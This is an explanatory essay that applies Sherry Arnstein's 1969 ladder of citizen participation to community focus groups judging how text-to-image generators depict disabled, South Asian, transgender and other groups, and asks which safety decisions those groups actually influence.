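# Arnstein's ladder of participation and community focus groups on text-to-image safety

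## What do community focus groups do for image generators, and which safety decisions are there to shape?

A text-to-image model, or image generator, is an AI model that produces pictures from a written prompt. These models depict some groups of people falsely or insultingly, and the engineers who build them often cannot recognize the mistake. Researchers at Google, Microsoft and several universities have therefore turned to community focus groups. In these moderated discussions, members of a social group, such as disabled people or Bangladeshis, judge how a model depicts them and what harm that does.

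In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of citizen participation in city planning by how much power they give citizens over a decision. Her ladder has eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She called three rungs in the middle tokenism, because there people get a hearing while others keep the right to decide. The ladder can also be used to ask whether communities in focus groups decide anything about image generators, or whether companies only ask for their views.

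### How developers build and filter an image generator

Developers first collect a very large number of captioned pictures, mostly from the web, and discard some of them. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers working on Parti, a Google model, removed sensitive records, text in languages other than English, "adult" images and their accompanying text, pairs in which the caption did not match the picture, and captions that were mostly numbers. Each step can go wrong. For instance, a filter for non-English words may also remove new English words that only certain social groups use, so the model never learns them.

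The developers train a neural network on what remains. In a diffusion model, the network learns to remove noise from pictures. Given a prompt, it starts from noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture that fits the text. *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh, 2023) credits this design with the best results of that time. Some newer systems work differently. The generator described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) is built into a language model and produces a picture piece by piece, much as the model produces a sentence. The version described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) can also reason about a request and search the web before it generates a picture.

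People who use a commercial image generator seldom have direct access to the model. Rismani and colleagues describe a chain of three parts: a classifier that screens the prompt, the model itself, and an output filter that blocks or flags a generated image before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document published in September 2026, describes the same basic chain with more layers. Separate checks cover the request before it reaches the image model, all input text and pictures, and the finished image.

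OpenAI tested this chain with prompts that its staff had designed to produce forbidden pictures. A forbidden picture got through for 1.09% of the prompts with one version of the model and 1.41% with the other. The named categories in the results include sexual content, hate, violence, extremism, self-harm, political content and abuse. None of them is for inaccurate portrayals of a group of people, which account for much of what focus groups complain about. A picture that mocks a group might count as hate, but one that merely portrays its members inaccurately probably would not.

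### Representational harm

This complaint is usually called representational harm, which is the harm done by depicting a group falsely or demeaningly, or by leaving it out. It differs from allocative harm, where a system deprives somebody of a job, a loan or a service. Bird and colleagues link representational harm to 11 of the 22 risks in their typology, including cultural, gender, class and disability bias.

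*Harm is not Universal* (Xu, Thieme and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from disability. Models have drawn the legs of wheelchair users as wheels, and have repeatedly put blindfolds on blind people going about their day. They have also drawn adults with dwarfism as children, and left them out of pictures that were supposed to show them.

A set of images can misrepresent a group even if no single image is at fault. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) tested the prompt "a person with a disability" and found a wheelchair in nearly every image. Many disabled people use wheelchairs, so any one of those images could be accurate, but the set leaves out disabled people who don't.

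Part of the cause is the data. Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, point out that pictures scraped from the web include too few disabled people, and that automatic filters for "low quality" images often discard the pictures of marginalised groups that do exist. Standard automatic scores don't reveal the problem, because authentic pictures of assistive devices often score low while wrong ones, such as a Braille display drawn as a sheet of paper, score high.

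Xu and colleagues contrast representational harm with the material that conventional filters look for, such as violence or sexual content. Testers provoke that material with hostile prompts, whereas representational harm appears in response to friendly prompts, including ones that community members wrote about their own daily lives. Ordinary safety testing misses much of this harm because a tester who uses only hostile prompts will not find it, and a tester from outside the group may see it without recognizing it. Thieme and colleagues cite a study by Hall and others in which annotators from outside a region tended to prefer exaggerated, stereotypical pictures of it to realistic ones.

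### What happens in a session

Researchers use focus groups for harm elicitation, which means asking affected people which outputs harm them and why. *AI's Regimes of Representation*, by Qadri, Shelby and colleagues at Google (2023), describes one such exercise, on South Asia, in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

The team recruited participants through their own contacts and by emailing academic mailing lists and cultural institutions. Of the 219 people who replied, they excluded anyone who knew the region only as a tourist or worked for a major technology firm. They invited 52 people, and 36 took part: 15 with knowledge of Pakistan, 13 of India and 8 of Bangladesh. Each received the local equivalent of $300. Participants had to speak English and 17 were academic researchers, so the team warn that the sample may lean towards upper-class city dwellers.

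Each participant then attended two 90-minute discussions in groups of seven to nine people from the same country. In the first, participants talked about good and bad depictions of their culture in other media, looked at sample images, and considered what would make a generated picture good or bad.

Between the two discussions, participants filled in a survey proposing prompts, along with landmarks, artists, festivals and historical figures that they thought would make a fair test. The researchers tried out the suggestions and reworded some. For example, "A day in Lahore" might have produced only daylight, so they changed it to "People spending their day in Lahore". They ended up with 120 prompts and ran each on two of four models.

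At the second discussion, each participant looked at four images for each of four or five prompts and noted what the model had done well and poorly before the group talked. One Pakistani participant listed the markets, frescoes and old woodwork that pictures of Peshawar could have included. The model had instead produced "a dusty street with a few rickshaws". Bangladeshi participants noticed that pictures of their country's Language Day contained Hindi text, an error that someone who reads neither script would miss.

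The participants' role ended there. The researchers transcribed the recordings and coded them, attaching short labels to passages and grouping the labels into themes. They found three kinds of failure: models did not recognise South Asian subjects, defaulted to dominant cultures (a plain "house of worship" became a Christian church), and repeated stereotypes. The team ended with recommendations for other computing researchers.

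Participants supplied the ideas for prompts and all of the judgements, while the researchers chose the final wording, the pictures and the themes. Qadri and colleagues did not generate images live in the session, for reasons of time and safety. They call the study community-centred and not participatory because they "remained arbiters of shown images".

Focus groups are good at showing what a picture means to the people it depicts, but poor at measuring how often such pictures occur. Four images per prompt are too few to establish a frequency, as the team also say. Researchers can do the counting afterwards. For *They only care to show us the wheelchair*, Mack and colleagues (2024) held eight focus groups with 25 disabled people, who described repeatedly seeing the same reductive depictions. The wheelchair count in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* came from an attempt to replicate that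 work on a larger scale.

Other teams have divided the work differently. In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations*, Bennett, Kane and Harrington (2025) let 21 participants write and edit their own prompts. Thieme and colleagues worked for three months with three advocacy organisations, membership bodies that speak for a community, under contracts that paid for their time. They asked each organisation what a good picture of its members looks like instead of what hurts, partly to spare people the distress of repeatedly seeing degrading images. With this approach, somebody else has to compile the list of harms. In the work of Xu and colleagues, researchers with long-standing ties to each community did so.

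### The seven safety decisions

"Safety" at an image company is a bundle of separate choices, made by different people at different times. Seven of them matter here.

| Safety decision | What it settles | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as harm | Which kinds of picture the company treats as unacceptable | Researchers or developers |
| Test prompts | Which requests testers try, and so which failures they can find | The company's evaluation staff |
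| Training data | Which pictures and captions the model learns from | Engineers and the product team, on requirements from the responsible-AI team and lawyers |
| Output filter and its threshold | Which finished images the software stops, and how suspicious an image must look first | The responsible-AI team and the product team |
| Usage policy | What users may ask for and do with the results | The company, in its published terms |
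| Release | Whether the model launches, waits, goes to some users only or comes off the market | The company's managers |
| Changes after release | What the company retrains, blocks or loosens once complaints and monitoring data arrive | The product and safety teams |

The right-hand column is a rough sketch, and much of it is based on Rismani and colleagues. They interviewed eight people with experience developing, evaluating or launching image generators, then drew a plausible chart of who instructs whom, filling some gaps with assumptions. Companies differ, and most do not publish their internal arrangements. Public documents contain especially little about release decisions. For example, OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 includes lengthy test results but does not identify who approved the launch.

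Some of these choices look more technical than they are, such as where to set an output filter's threshold. The filter typically scores each image for how likely it is to break a rule, and somebody has to pick the score at which it blocks the image. The filter lets degrading pictures reach users if the threshold is too loose, and blocks harmless pictures as well if it is too strict. When those harmless pictures are mostly of one group, a measure meant to protect its members removes them from view. Rismani and colleagues list a system that cannot produce images of some racially marginalised groups among the possible hazards. A community could reasonably want a say in setting the threshold, but participants who see only a handful of finished images have no way of knowing that it exists.

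The order of decisions also limits what focus groups can change. Developers choose a model's training data before they have any of its images to show participants. Participants' comments can still change the definition of harm, the next round of test prompts or the filter. But they can change the training data only for a later model, and only if someone inside the company remembers them. Rismani and colleagues identify a smaller version of this problem between teams, where the responsible-AI team may hand over its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them.

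A finding can therefore change one decision and leave another unchanged. For example, Xu and colleagues at Microsoft addressed the childlike depiction of adults with dwarfism by including "infantilizing adults" among six harms in a new safety guideline, a written definition of harmful output that people or software apply to images. They wrote a second guideline for blind people and those with low vision, and two advocacy organisations helped to check and refine both texts. Disability experts then applied the dwarfism guideline to 1,200 generated images that existing detectors had all rated safe, and judged 37.5% of them harmful.

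That changes what counts as harm, at least within the study, and a company could build an output filter on the new definition. But the images came from three models that were already on the market, and Xu and colleagues used them to argue for better detectors. The procedure gave the two organisations no opportunity to hold back a launch or ask for a model's withdrawal, so a company could adopt the guideline in full and still release its next model on schedule.

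The organisations influenced the guideline, in that their input changed it. Influence does not by itself give a group authority, which is a recognised right to make, block or reopen a decision. Authority does not guarantee influence either, because a community representative with a formal vote on release might be outvoted every time. Most projects do not give outsiders a vote. Thieme and colleagues cite a review by Delgado and others, which found that AI projects mostly consult outsiders, asking them to state their preferences once or to comment on an interface.

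## What separates one rung of Arnstein's ladder from the next?

Consultation is the fourth rung of the ladder. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein called it a sham when officials offer nothing more, because citizens then have no assurance that anyone will take their views into account. Placation is the fifth rung and partnership is the sixth. Her definitions are short and sometimes overlap, so it helps to read them alongside her cases.

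### Three federal programmes and a definition

The cases come from American cities in the 1960s. Urban renewal began as slum clearance under the Housing Act of 1949. Burke (1971), in *The Threat to Citizen Participation in Model Cities*, recounts that many cities had citizens' advisory committees after 1954, mainly to get the programme good publicity and links with business. The more ambitious anti-poverty programme of 1964 promised the "maximum feasible participation" of the poor, and the federal government paid neighbourhood groups directly, bypassing city hall.

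Mayors resented this. The third programme, Model Cities, was partly a response to their complaints, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Model Cities*. President Lyndon Johnson signed it into law in November 1966, and it eventually covered about 150 places. Each received federal money to plan how to renew its poorest neighbourhoods. Cities had to provide "widespread citizen participation", but the money went through the elected city council, which had a final veto over the plan.

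Arnstein campaigned against segregation in southern hospitals, then spent a year as chief adviser on citizen participation at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which ran Model Cities. According to the American Planning Association's *Building That Well-Known Ladder of Citizen Participation*, the ladder grew out of a technical bulletin that she and her colleagues produced there after interviewing programme directors.

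Arnstein had circulated an earlier scale within HUD in March 1967, also with eight levels: inform, consult, joint planning, negotiate, decide, delegate, advocate planning and neighbourhood control. None of these names corresponds to manipulation, therapy or placation. Her 1969 ladder included arrangements that officials called participation but she did not.

Arnstein treats citizen participation as another term for citizen power. She means a redistribution of power that lets the "have-nots", her term for poor people and minorities shut out of politics and the economy, help to set goals, allocate tax money, run programmes and share out contracts. Without that redistribution, she argues, participation lets powerholders claim that they considered every side while only some sides benefit. High attendance and friendly meetings therefore do not move a project up the ladder.

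### Manipulation, therapy and informing

On the lowest rung, manipulation, officials put people on committees to "educate" them or win their support. Arnstein gives an example from an unnamed city, where members of a neighbourhood council sign a proposal for a centre meant to bring doctors, welfare workers and employment specialists under one roof. The centre costs $2 million a year but only refers residents to the same agencies across town, which now refuse to talk to anyone without a referral slip. Nobody had asked whether the neighbourhood needed such a centre, but officials could present the members' signatures as grassroots support.

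On the next rung, therapy, officials treat the participants as the problem. In Pennsylvania, a hospital doctor sent a father home with his seriously ill baby and told him to feed it sugar water. The baby died that afternoon. When the father complained to the board of the local anti-poverty agency, the board invited him to child-care sessions for parents and promised that someone would telephone the hospital's director, but it did not investigate the hospital. Arnstein thought therapy was in some respects worse than manipulation, because it is arrogant as well as dishonest. She classed both as non-participation.

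Informing is the lowest of the three rungs that Arnstein called tokenism. She thought that telling people their rights and options can be the most important first step towards real participation. But too often the information flows only from officials to citizens and arrives late in the planning, when people have no way to reply and no power to negotiate.

Arnstein's example is a Model Cities meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, on where to put six playgrounds for small children. The neighbourhood was half black and half white, and the city proposed four for the white district and two for the black one. When several black representatives objected, an official gave a long technical answer about available property and costs per square foot. Most of the residents plainly did not understand it. Federal observers could see that the budget allowed a fairer distribution, but the residents endorsed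 the city's proposal.

Those residents were elected by their neighbours, and they discussed the proposal for an hour before approving it. Arnstein still placed the meeting on the third rung, which suggests that she judged participation by the power people had in practice rather than by their formal standing. An endorsement means little if the people giving it cannot check what an official tells them and do not know the alternatives.

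### Consultation and placation

Consultation adds a way for citizens to give their views. Officials ask for opinions, usually through surveys, neighbourhood meetings or public hearings, but nothing obliges them to act on the answers. Arnstein called participation that stops there a "window-dressing ritual", in which officials measure success by how many people came or filled in a questionnaire.

Arnstein's main example is a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, about a proposed Model Cities grant. Members of a parents' association from the Hill neighbourhood demanded to know why residents had not helped write the proposal. The director of the local anti-poverty agency replied that it was only a request for planning money, and that residents would be deeply involved once the money came. He then asked the 300 people present for a show of hands on each component, starting with who was in favour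 of a health clinic, which an observer compared to asking who was in favour of motherhood.

The residents could vote for or against each item, but they had no say in choosing the items. Arnstein found the same weakness in attitude surveys. Survey after survey showed that poor mothers wanted playgrounds most, but most of them had answered without knowing what else they could ask for, and had assumed that a small request was most likely to be granted. She suggests they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free prepaid health insurance was possible. So a consultation can record people's answers accurately and still mislead, because whoever writes the questions has already decided what people may ask for.

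Placation is the top rung of tokenism, and Arnstein describes two forms of it. In one, officials hand-pick a few poor people for a body such as a housing authority or police commission, where the established members hold most of the seats and can outvote them. In the other, citizens on an advisory or planning committee can advise and plan indefinitely, but officials keep the right to judge whether the advice is legitimate or feasible.

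Consultation and placation are hard to tell apart because officials decide in both. Arnstein writes that citizens begin to have some influence at the placation rung, but that can't be the whole difference, because in her Denver example consultation alone changed the city's plans. A better marker is the citizens' position in the process. A survey respondent gives an opinion and has no further part, whereas a committee member has a recognised role, sees plans as they develop and can raise a point again at the next meeting.

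The right to judge feasibility lets officials turn down a proposal on technical grounds without arguing about whether it is fair, much as the official in Providence did with his costs per square foot. According to Arnstein, how much citizens get out of placation depends largely on the quality of the technical help they have in stating their priorities and on how well the community has organised to press for those priorities.

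Arnstein judged that the vast majority of Model Cities programmes stood on the placation rung or lower. HUD had not required cities to put poor residents on decision-making boards, only to give citizens "access" to the decision-making process. Many mayors took this as permission to keep residents in an advisory role. A HUD staff study in the summer of 1968 found residents who attended three to five meetings a week without knowing their basic rights, such as the right to refuse help from city technicians they distrusted.

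### Partnership, delegated power and citizen control

At the partnership rung, citizens and powerholders negotiate ground rules and agree to share planning and decisions, for example through a joint board with a procedure for settling deadlocks. The boundary below this rung is the most important on the ladder because neither side in a partnership can change the rules alone, whereas officials can rewrite an advisory committee's terms whenever they choose.

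Arnstein gives the example of Philadelphia, where the city wrote an application of more than 400 pages for Model Cities money and asked community leaders to endorse it at a hastily called meeting. The leaders protested that nobody had consulted them, and one spokesman threatened to mobilise the neighbourhood against the application unless the city allowed a couple of weeks for changes. The officials agreed. At the next meeting the residents handed over a new section on citizen participation, which replaced a weak advisory role with shared power, and the city included it word for word.

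Under the new terms the residents' organisation, the Area Wide Council, held five of the eleven seats on the policy-making committee. It also received more than $20,000 a month under a contract with the city's Model Cities agency, which it spent on its own planners, technicians and community organisers, and on payments of $7 a meeting to citizen leaders. The organisation could propose plans as well as review those of city agencies. The Model Cities agency could not submit any plan to the city council until the organisation had reviewed it and the two sides had negotiated their differences.

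Residents in Philadelphia held only five of eleven seats. Being in the minority is a weakness on the placation rung, but it mattered less here because residents could hold up a plan by refusing to settle, without having to win a vote. They also had their own experts to advise them on when refusing was worthwhile, and a federation of neighbourhood groups behind them.

On the seventh rung, delegated power, citizens have the dominant say over a particular plan or programme. Usually they hold a clear majority of seats on a board with real, specified powers. In another version Arnstein allows for, citizens and officials work in separate groups, and the citizens have a veto if negotiation fails. She thought this might suit residents too embittered to sit down with city hall.

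New Haven is her example here too. After the show-of-hands meeting and a long history of similar exercises, residents of the Hill demanded control of the programme. They formed a corporation, and the city delegated preparation of the entire Model Cities plan to it. The corporation received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 HUD planning grant to hire its own staff and consultants. It also held 11 of the 21 seats on the board that would review its plan. Burke writes that it ran the programme virtually on its own. New Haven appears on both the fourth and the seventh rungs, so a rung describes an arrangement at a particular time rather than a city.

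On the top rung, citizen control, residents govern a programme or institution, are in full charge of its policy and management, and can negotiate the conditions under which outsiders may change them. One example is a farmers' cooperative in Selma, Alabama, which sold food and livestock from ten counties. Its elected board consisted of two poor black farmers from each county, and its membership reached 1,150 in the first year, even though opponents used force to stop its trucks on the way to market. The cooperative had about $1 million in federal grants, so a group can have citizen control in this sense while relying on outside money. Arnstein remarks that nobody in the country has absolute control.

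Only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities got this far and shared significant power with residents, and in all but one of them residents had forced the city to do so. They threatened to oppose the city's grant, sent delegations to Washington and used what Arnstein calls abrasive language. She concluded that the powerless have historically had to take power because those who hold it rarely offer it. The exception was Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city hall proposed sharing power and helped residents draft a local law. The law set up a board of 16 elected residents and 8 appointed members that could approve plans and budgets and hire and fire staff. Cambridge shows that an institution can give up power voluntarily, but one city out of 15 is slim evidence that institutions generally do so.

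### Five tests for placing a case

Arnstein's 1969 article gives no procedure for placing a new case on the ladder, but the way she sorts her examples suggests five questions. The answers differ for a typical advisory committee, for Philadelphia and for New Haven.

| Question | Typical advisory committee (placation) | Philadelphia (partnership) | New Haven (delegated power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the agenda? | City agencies draft plans and residents comment | Both sides can propose plans | The residents' corporation writes the plan |
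| Who can block a plan before it reaches the city council? | Officials | Either side, by refusing to settle | The residents' majority on the reviewing board |
| Who holds the seats? | Officials and established groups hold most or all of them | Residents hold 5 of 11 | Residents hold 11 of 21 |
| Who pays for independent technical help? | Usually nobody, so residents rely on city staff | The city, within a contract worth over $20,000 a month | The city, from $110,000 of a $117,000 grant |
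| To whom do representatives answer? | Often to no organised group | Neighbourhood groups in 16 local "hubs" | A corporation that residents created |
| Who has the final veto? | The city council | The city council | The city council |

The last row is not one of the tests. It is there because the answer never changes.

Whether residents can block a plan and how many seats they hold do most to determine the rung. If they can advise but cannot block anything, they are on the placation rung at best. If they can block a plan but cannot pass one by themselves, they are in a partnership. If they hold a working majority on a body with real powers, they have delegated power. Control of the agenda also matters on the lower rungs. The New Haven meeting and the playground surveys were hollow because the participants did not control the list of options.

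Technical help and accountability mostly affect whether people can use the rights they have. Arnstein cites a February 1969 report by OSTI, a private firm that trained residents in Model Cities programmes in the north-east. Some citizens there were directly responsible for writing the plans, but they had so little time and independent help that they produced very traditional ones.

Paying participants is fair, but it does not move a project up the ladder. People can ask for or receive money on the consultation rung as well as in a partnership. In the 1960s, some residents were so tired of surveys that they demanded a fee for interviews, and Philadelphia's citizen leaders received $7 a meeting. Giving a community money to hire and dismiss its own experts does more, because residents then don't have to rely on explanations from the people they are bargaining with.

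### The veto that city councils kept

On Arnstein's ladder, a group can have real power even if somebody else can overrule it at the end. Federal law gave every city council the last word on its Model Cities plan, but she still called Philadelphia's a partnership and New Haven's delegated power. The council's veto ruled out only the top rung. No Model City could qualify as citizen control, she wrote, because final approval and accountability rested with the city council.

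This may look inconsistent, because she also defines placation by the powerholders' continued right to decide. The cases suggest that the difference lies in who shapes the plan. On the placation rung, officials collect advice and then write whatever plan they like. In New Haven, the council could reject the plan, but residents wrote it and held the majority on the board that reviewed it. In Philadelphia, no plan could reach the council until the residents had negotiated over it. A council that can only approve or reject a plan residents have shaped has less power than one that can also shape the plan itself.

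The Area Wide Council believed it had enough neighbourhood support to bargain over any last-minute objections from the city council. A veto is weaker in practice than in law if using it would seriously hurt politicians politically. How much weaker is hard to predict, because it depends on whether the neighbourhood's support holds.

A company's final authority over releasing an image generator does not necessarily make community participation in its other decisions tokenism. A community might share real authority over the definition of harm or the choice of test prompts but have none over the launch. Placing a project on the ladder therefore starts with specifying which decision is being assessed.

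### How the Philadelphia partnership ended

Arnstein's article appeared in a journal issue dated July 1969. By early that month, HUD and the city had broken up her main example of a partnership. The plan at that point involved seven new non-profit corporations, with the Area Wide Council choosing most of the directors of four. HUD saw a conflict of interest, because the same organisation would help plan, run and evaluate the programmes. On June 9 the city told HUD that the council would nominate no more than a third of the directors. On July 3 HUD accepted this and added that the council could choose none after the first year.

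Neither the city nor HUD had consulted the residents' organisation about these changes, although its whole role depended on them. The organisation refused a new contract on those terms, and the city began setting up another citizens' group. In *North City Area-Wide Council, Inc. v. George W. Romney*, Judge Adams (1970) held for a federal appeals court that HUD had broken the law by making such basic changes without citizen participation. But he wrote that the issue was "not citizen veto or even approval". The law gave residents a right to consultation and negotiation over major decisions, which is less than Arnstein had described in Philadelphia.

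The victory changed little. A second appeal ruling by Judge Biggs (1972), in *North City Area-Wide Council, Inc. v. George W. Romney*, ordered the city to reinstate the council and negotiate in good faith. When the case came back for a third time later that year, the two sides were stuck on the same point as in June 1969. By then the city had run the programme without the council for three years. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia calls the council's success in court a pyrrhic victory.

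The partnership failed because HUD and the mayor's administration rewrote the ground rules, which a partnership is supposed to prevent. The city council's veto played no part. Burke partly blames the contract, which repeated the language of the federal law without defining the right to participate, and which expired in the middle of the dispute. He recommends that such contracts spell out the scope of participation, or that a city put the rules into a local law, as Cambridge did.

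The fifth test also mattered. HUD's standards called for leaders whom residents accept as representing their interests. In the third appeal ruling, *North City Area-Wide Council, Inc. v. George W. Romney* (1972), the Third Circuit noted the organisation's admission that it had held no board elections since before May 1969, and upheld an order to hold them. Without recent elections, an organisation has trouble proving that it still speaks for the neighbourhood, and officials can more easily find somebody else who claims to.

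### What Arnstein left out

Arnstein called her typology deliberately provocative and listed several of its limits. One is that it sets powerless citizens against the powerful as if each were a single bloc, when both contain rival interests and splinter groups. She kept the simplification because, in most cases, the have-nots did see the powerful as one "system", and the powerful saw the have-nots as an undifferentiated mass. This supports the ladder as a description of how the two sides saw each other, but it does not help decide which residents should hold a community's seats.

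Arnstein also warned that there might really be 150 rungs, with less sharp distinctions between them, and that some features she used to illustrate one rung could appear on others. Her example is employment. Officials may hire poor people for their skills, to placate them or to silence them, and some mayors privately boasted of hiring militant black leaders to muzzle them and ruin their standing in the community. A single feature of a project, such as having a community member on the payroll, is therefore not enough to place it on a particular rung.

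The ladder also leaves out the obstacles to reaching its higher rungs. Arnstein names racism, paternalism and resistance to giving up power among powerholders. She also names poor communities' lack of political resources and knowledge, and the difficulty of organising a representative and accountable group among people who have good reason to distrust the exercise. A low rung shows that citizens lack power over a decision, but not which obstacle is responsible.

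Arnstein also lists the objections to community control, the top rung, which are that it encourages separatism, splits up public services, costs more, opens the door to opportunists from within the community, and can leave residents in charge of a programme with too little money to succeed. She writes that these arguments should be taken seriously, but so should the reply that every other way of ending residents' victimisation has failed.

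Arnstein expected the ladder to apply well beyond city planning. She named churches, universities, schools and police departments, and said big business was "likely to be next" on the list of targets, but she gave no example from a company. Federal law required participation in all her Model Cities cases, and an outside funder could withhold the money. This is why a threat to oppose Philadelphia's application carried so much weight.

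## Which rung do focus groups about image generators reach?

Most focus groups about image generators reach consultation, the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder. Participants give opinions, often well-informed ones, but nobody has promised to act on them. How well a study fits that rung depends on who asked the questions and what they could change. Five studies differ a good deal on both.

Qadri and colleagues at Google worked with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. Mack and colleagues held eight focus groups with 25 disabled people. In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) surveyed 35 non-cisgender people (a term that includes transgender and non-binary people) and interviewed four of them. In *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues from the universities of Southampton and Nottingham and King's College London ran workshops on culture.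 Bennett, Kane and Harrington (2025) asked 21 people to test image generators with their own prompts.

Three of the five studies involved overlapping groups of researchers from Google, which makes image generators, so the five are less independent than they look. According to CREATE, an accessibility research centre at the University of Washington, Mack's team included four scientists from Google Research: Rida Qadri, Remi Denton, Shaun Kane and Cynthia Bennett. Three of the four had already worked on the South Asian study, and Bennett and Kane later wrote the 2025 study with Christina Harrington.

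### What participants noticed

Bangladeshi participants in Qadri's study proposed prompts with the word "Deshi", which refers to Bangladeshi people, whereas Indians and Pakistanis say "Desi". The participants thought the people in the resulting pictures looked like they were from Rajasthan, in India. An outside tester would have been unlikely to think of that prompt, and even less likely to see what was wrong with the result.

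Other complaints were about how the model depicted groups within a country. Prompts for "Indian food" and "Indian women" produced subjects that participants recognised as upper-caste and North Indian. One participant was an academic and a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy. In pictures of "Daily life of a Dalit person" she found dirt and hardship but no songs, dances or celebrations. When a prompt asked for a Dalit family celebrating the festival of Diwali, the pictures showed upper-caste customs. Participants from other castes did not describe these stereotypes, so this finding depended on who took part.

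Ungless and colleagues put questions to the community and also had six annotators from their own institutions label 984 images from three models. The annotators found nudity in 12% of the images for prompts with trans identity terms and 14% for "two-spirit", an identity term from indigenous North American cultures. Both rates were significantly higher than the rate for prompts that did not mention trans status.

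The filters made things worse by blocking some harmless pictures of transgender people, and they did not reliably stop degrading ones. Stable Diffusion's filter replaced some images with a black square, most often when the prompt contained the word "transgender", but let other pornographic images through. DALL·E 2 refused some prompts for a portrait of a smiling transgender person stroking a dog, probably because of the word "stroking", but accepted the same request for a man or woman when the prompt didn't specify whether they were transgender.

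In the British workshops, people from eight countries judged 312 images that Google's Gemini had made of subjects such as birthdays, breakfasts and families in their own countries. They saw stereotypes in nearly three-quarters of the images, and something demeaning in about half of those. But the national groups differed over whether the stereotypes were demeaning. Swiss evaluators found stereotypes in every picture of Switzerland and called none of them demeaning, because the pictures matched the idealised image that the country promotes to tourists. Ugandan evaluators found 60% of their pictures demeaning, and one worried that such images would put visitors off. Each group had only three or four members, so the percentages are weak evidence of national opinion. Still, the differences suggest that a developer who only counts stereotypes will not learn which ones people want removed.

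Mack's participants proposed modest changes to the product, such as showing several varied pictures for each prompt and including the prompt with any picture that people share. Bennett, Kane and Harrington tested a remedy that developers often suggest, writing a better prompt. Their participants edited their prompts repeatedly, but this largely failed to improve the pictures.

### Who made the decisions in each study

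| Study | Who framed the question | Who chose the prompts and pictures | Who analysed the results | Who received the recommendations | Product change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qadri and colleagues | Google researchers | Participants suggested prompts; researchers reworded them and generated the pictures | The four Google authors | Computing researchers | None reported |
| Mack and colleagues | University of Washington and Google researchers | Participants judged a collection of pictures that researchers had probably assembled | The research team | Researchers working on evaluation and development | None announced in the abstract |
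| Ungless and colleagues | University researchers, one of them non-cisgender | The researchers | The researchers | Developers and researchers | None reported |
| Kiden and colleagues | University researchers, who changed course after participants objected | Participants made pictures in the workshops; researchers set the prompts for the later evaluation | The research team, using evaluators' ratings and comments | Researchers, developers and the public | None reported |
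| Bennett, Kane and Harrington | The researchers | Participants wrote and edited their own prompts | The research team | Researchers working on evaluation | None announced in the abstract |

Participants had more say over prompts than over anything else. In Qadri's study, the researchers tested participants' suggestions, avoided prompts that failed for reasons unrelated to culture, and sometimes merged two ideas, such as a garment and a painter's style. They then randomly assigned each prompt to two of the four models and showed participants the first two images from each. This left the researchers little room to pick flattering or embarrassing images, so they controlled what participants saw mainly through the wording of the prompts. Participants could not generate images themselves.

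Kiden and colleagues removed that restriction in workshops they held in March and April 2025. Groups typed requests into Gemini together and added details one at a time. One group asked for children engaging with technology, then specified African children, and then children in a Congolese village. This let participants follow up a suspicion immediately. One noticed that the African children looked "regimented", while the children in the first picture seemed to be somewhere like a museum.

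Control over the analysis matters at least as much, because whoever writes up the results decides what to do with disagreement. The Nigerian evaluators in Kiden's study called only 3% of their pictures demeaning, but they disagreed about one picture of "a person in Nigeria". The only woman in the group, who was also the only evaluator still living in Nigeria, found it demeaning, while two men rated it highly. Kiden and colleagues reported this dispute, but they could have published only the percentage, which doesn't show it, and the evaluators had no say in that choice.

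Qadri and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They call their study "a limited form of community-engagement" and hope that in future work communities will help set the research agenda and analyse the results.

### Does the work deserve a higher rung than consultation?

In one respect, these studies clearly improve on the consultations Arnstein criticised. Residents at the New Haven meeting could vote for or against a health clinic but could not propose anything else, whereas Qadri's participants raised the issues themselves. The researchers deliberately asked open questions, and offered anonymous whiteboards and smaller breakout groups for people who were reluctant to speak up. Bennett, Kane and Harrington went further by letting participants choose the topics, as well as the words used to describe their own bodies and conditions.

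The best evidence for a higher rung comes from the British workshops. Kiden and colleagues had collected a long list of cultural elements, from clothing to festivals, and planned to turn it into a benchmark, a standard test that gives every model a score. Participants objected, especially those who worked in cultural studies, arguing that no universal test could judge a culture and that the researchers should go back to the communities concerned.

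The team replaced the benchmark with a procedure in which members of a culture first write down what they expect a picture to show and what it should leave out. They then generate at least three images for each prompt, rate each image against those expectations, and discuss their ratings with others from the same culture.

Participants influenced that decision but had no authority over it, since the researchers could have built the benchmark anyway. In Arnstein's Denver example, a consultation also changed the plans of people who were free to ignore it. Of the 34 workshop participants, 29 described themselves as experts in a relevant subject such as cultural studies or AI. Researchers may listen more readily to fellow specialists than to the people Arnstein called have-nots.

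Placation would require a continuing place in the process, such as a seat on an advisory committee. Qadri's participants came closest, because they met twice, three weeks apart, and saw at the second meeting what the researchers had done with their suggestions. But by then the researchers had finalised the prompts and generated the pictures, and there was no third meeting where participants could object to the themes or ask what Google had done about them. The advocacy organisations that worked with Microsoft had a longer role. None of the five studies let participants block anything, which rules out partnership and the rungs above it.

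### Or a lower one?

The survey by Ungless and colleagues shows how consultation can become more like the kind of survey that Arnstein distrusted. The researchers offered respondents seven ways for a model to handle words such as "transgender": leaving the model alone, training it on more pictures of non-cisgender people, and five simple rules, such as ignoring the word or adding a warning that the picture might offend. Respondents strongly disliked the rules and greatly preferred more training data, though some feared that a labelled collection of pictures of a marginalised group would be dangerous.

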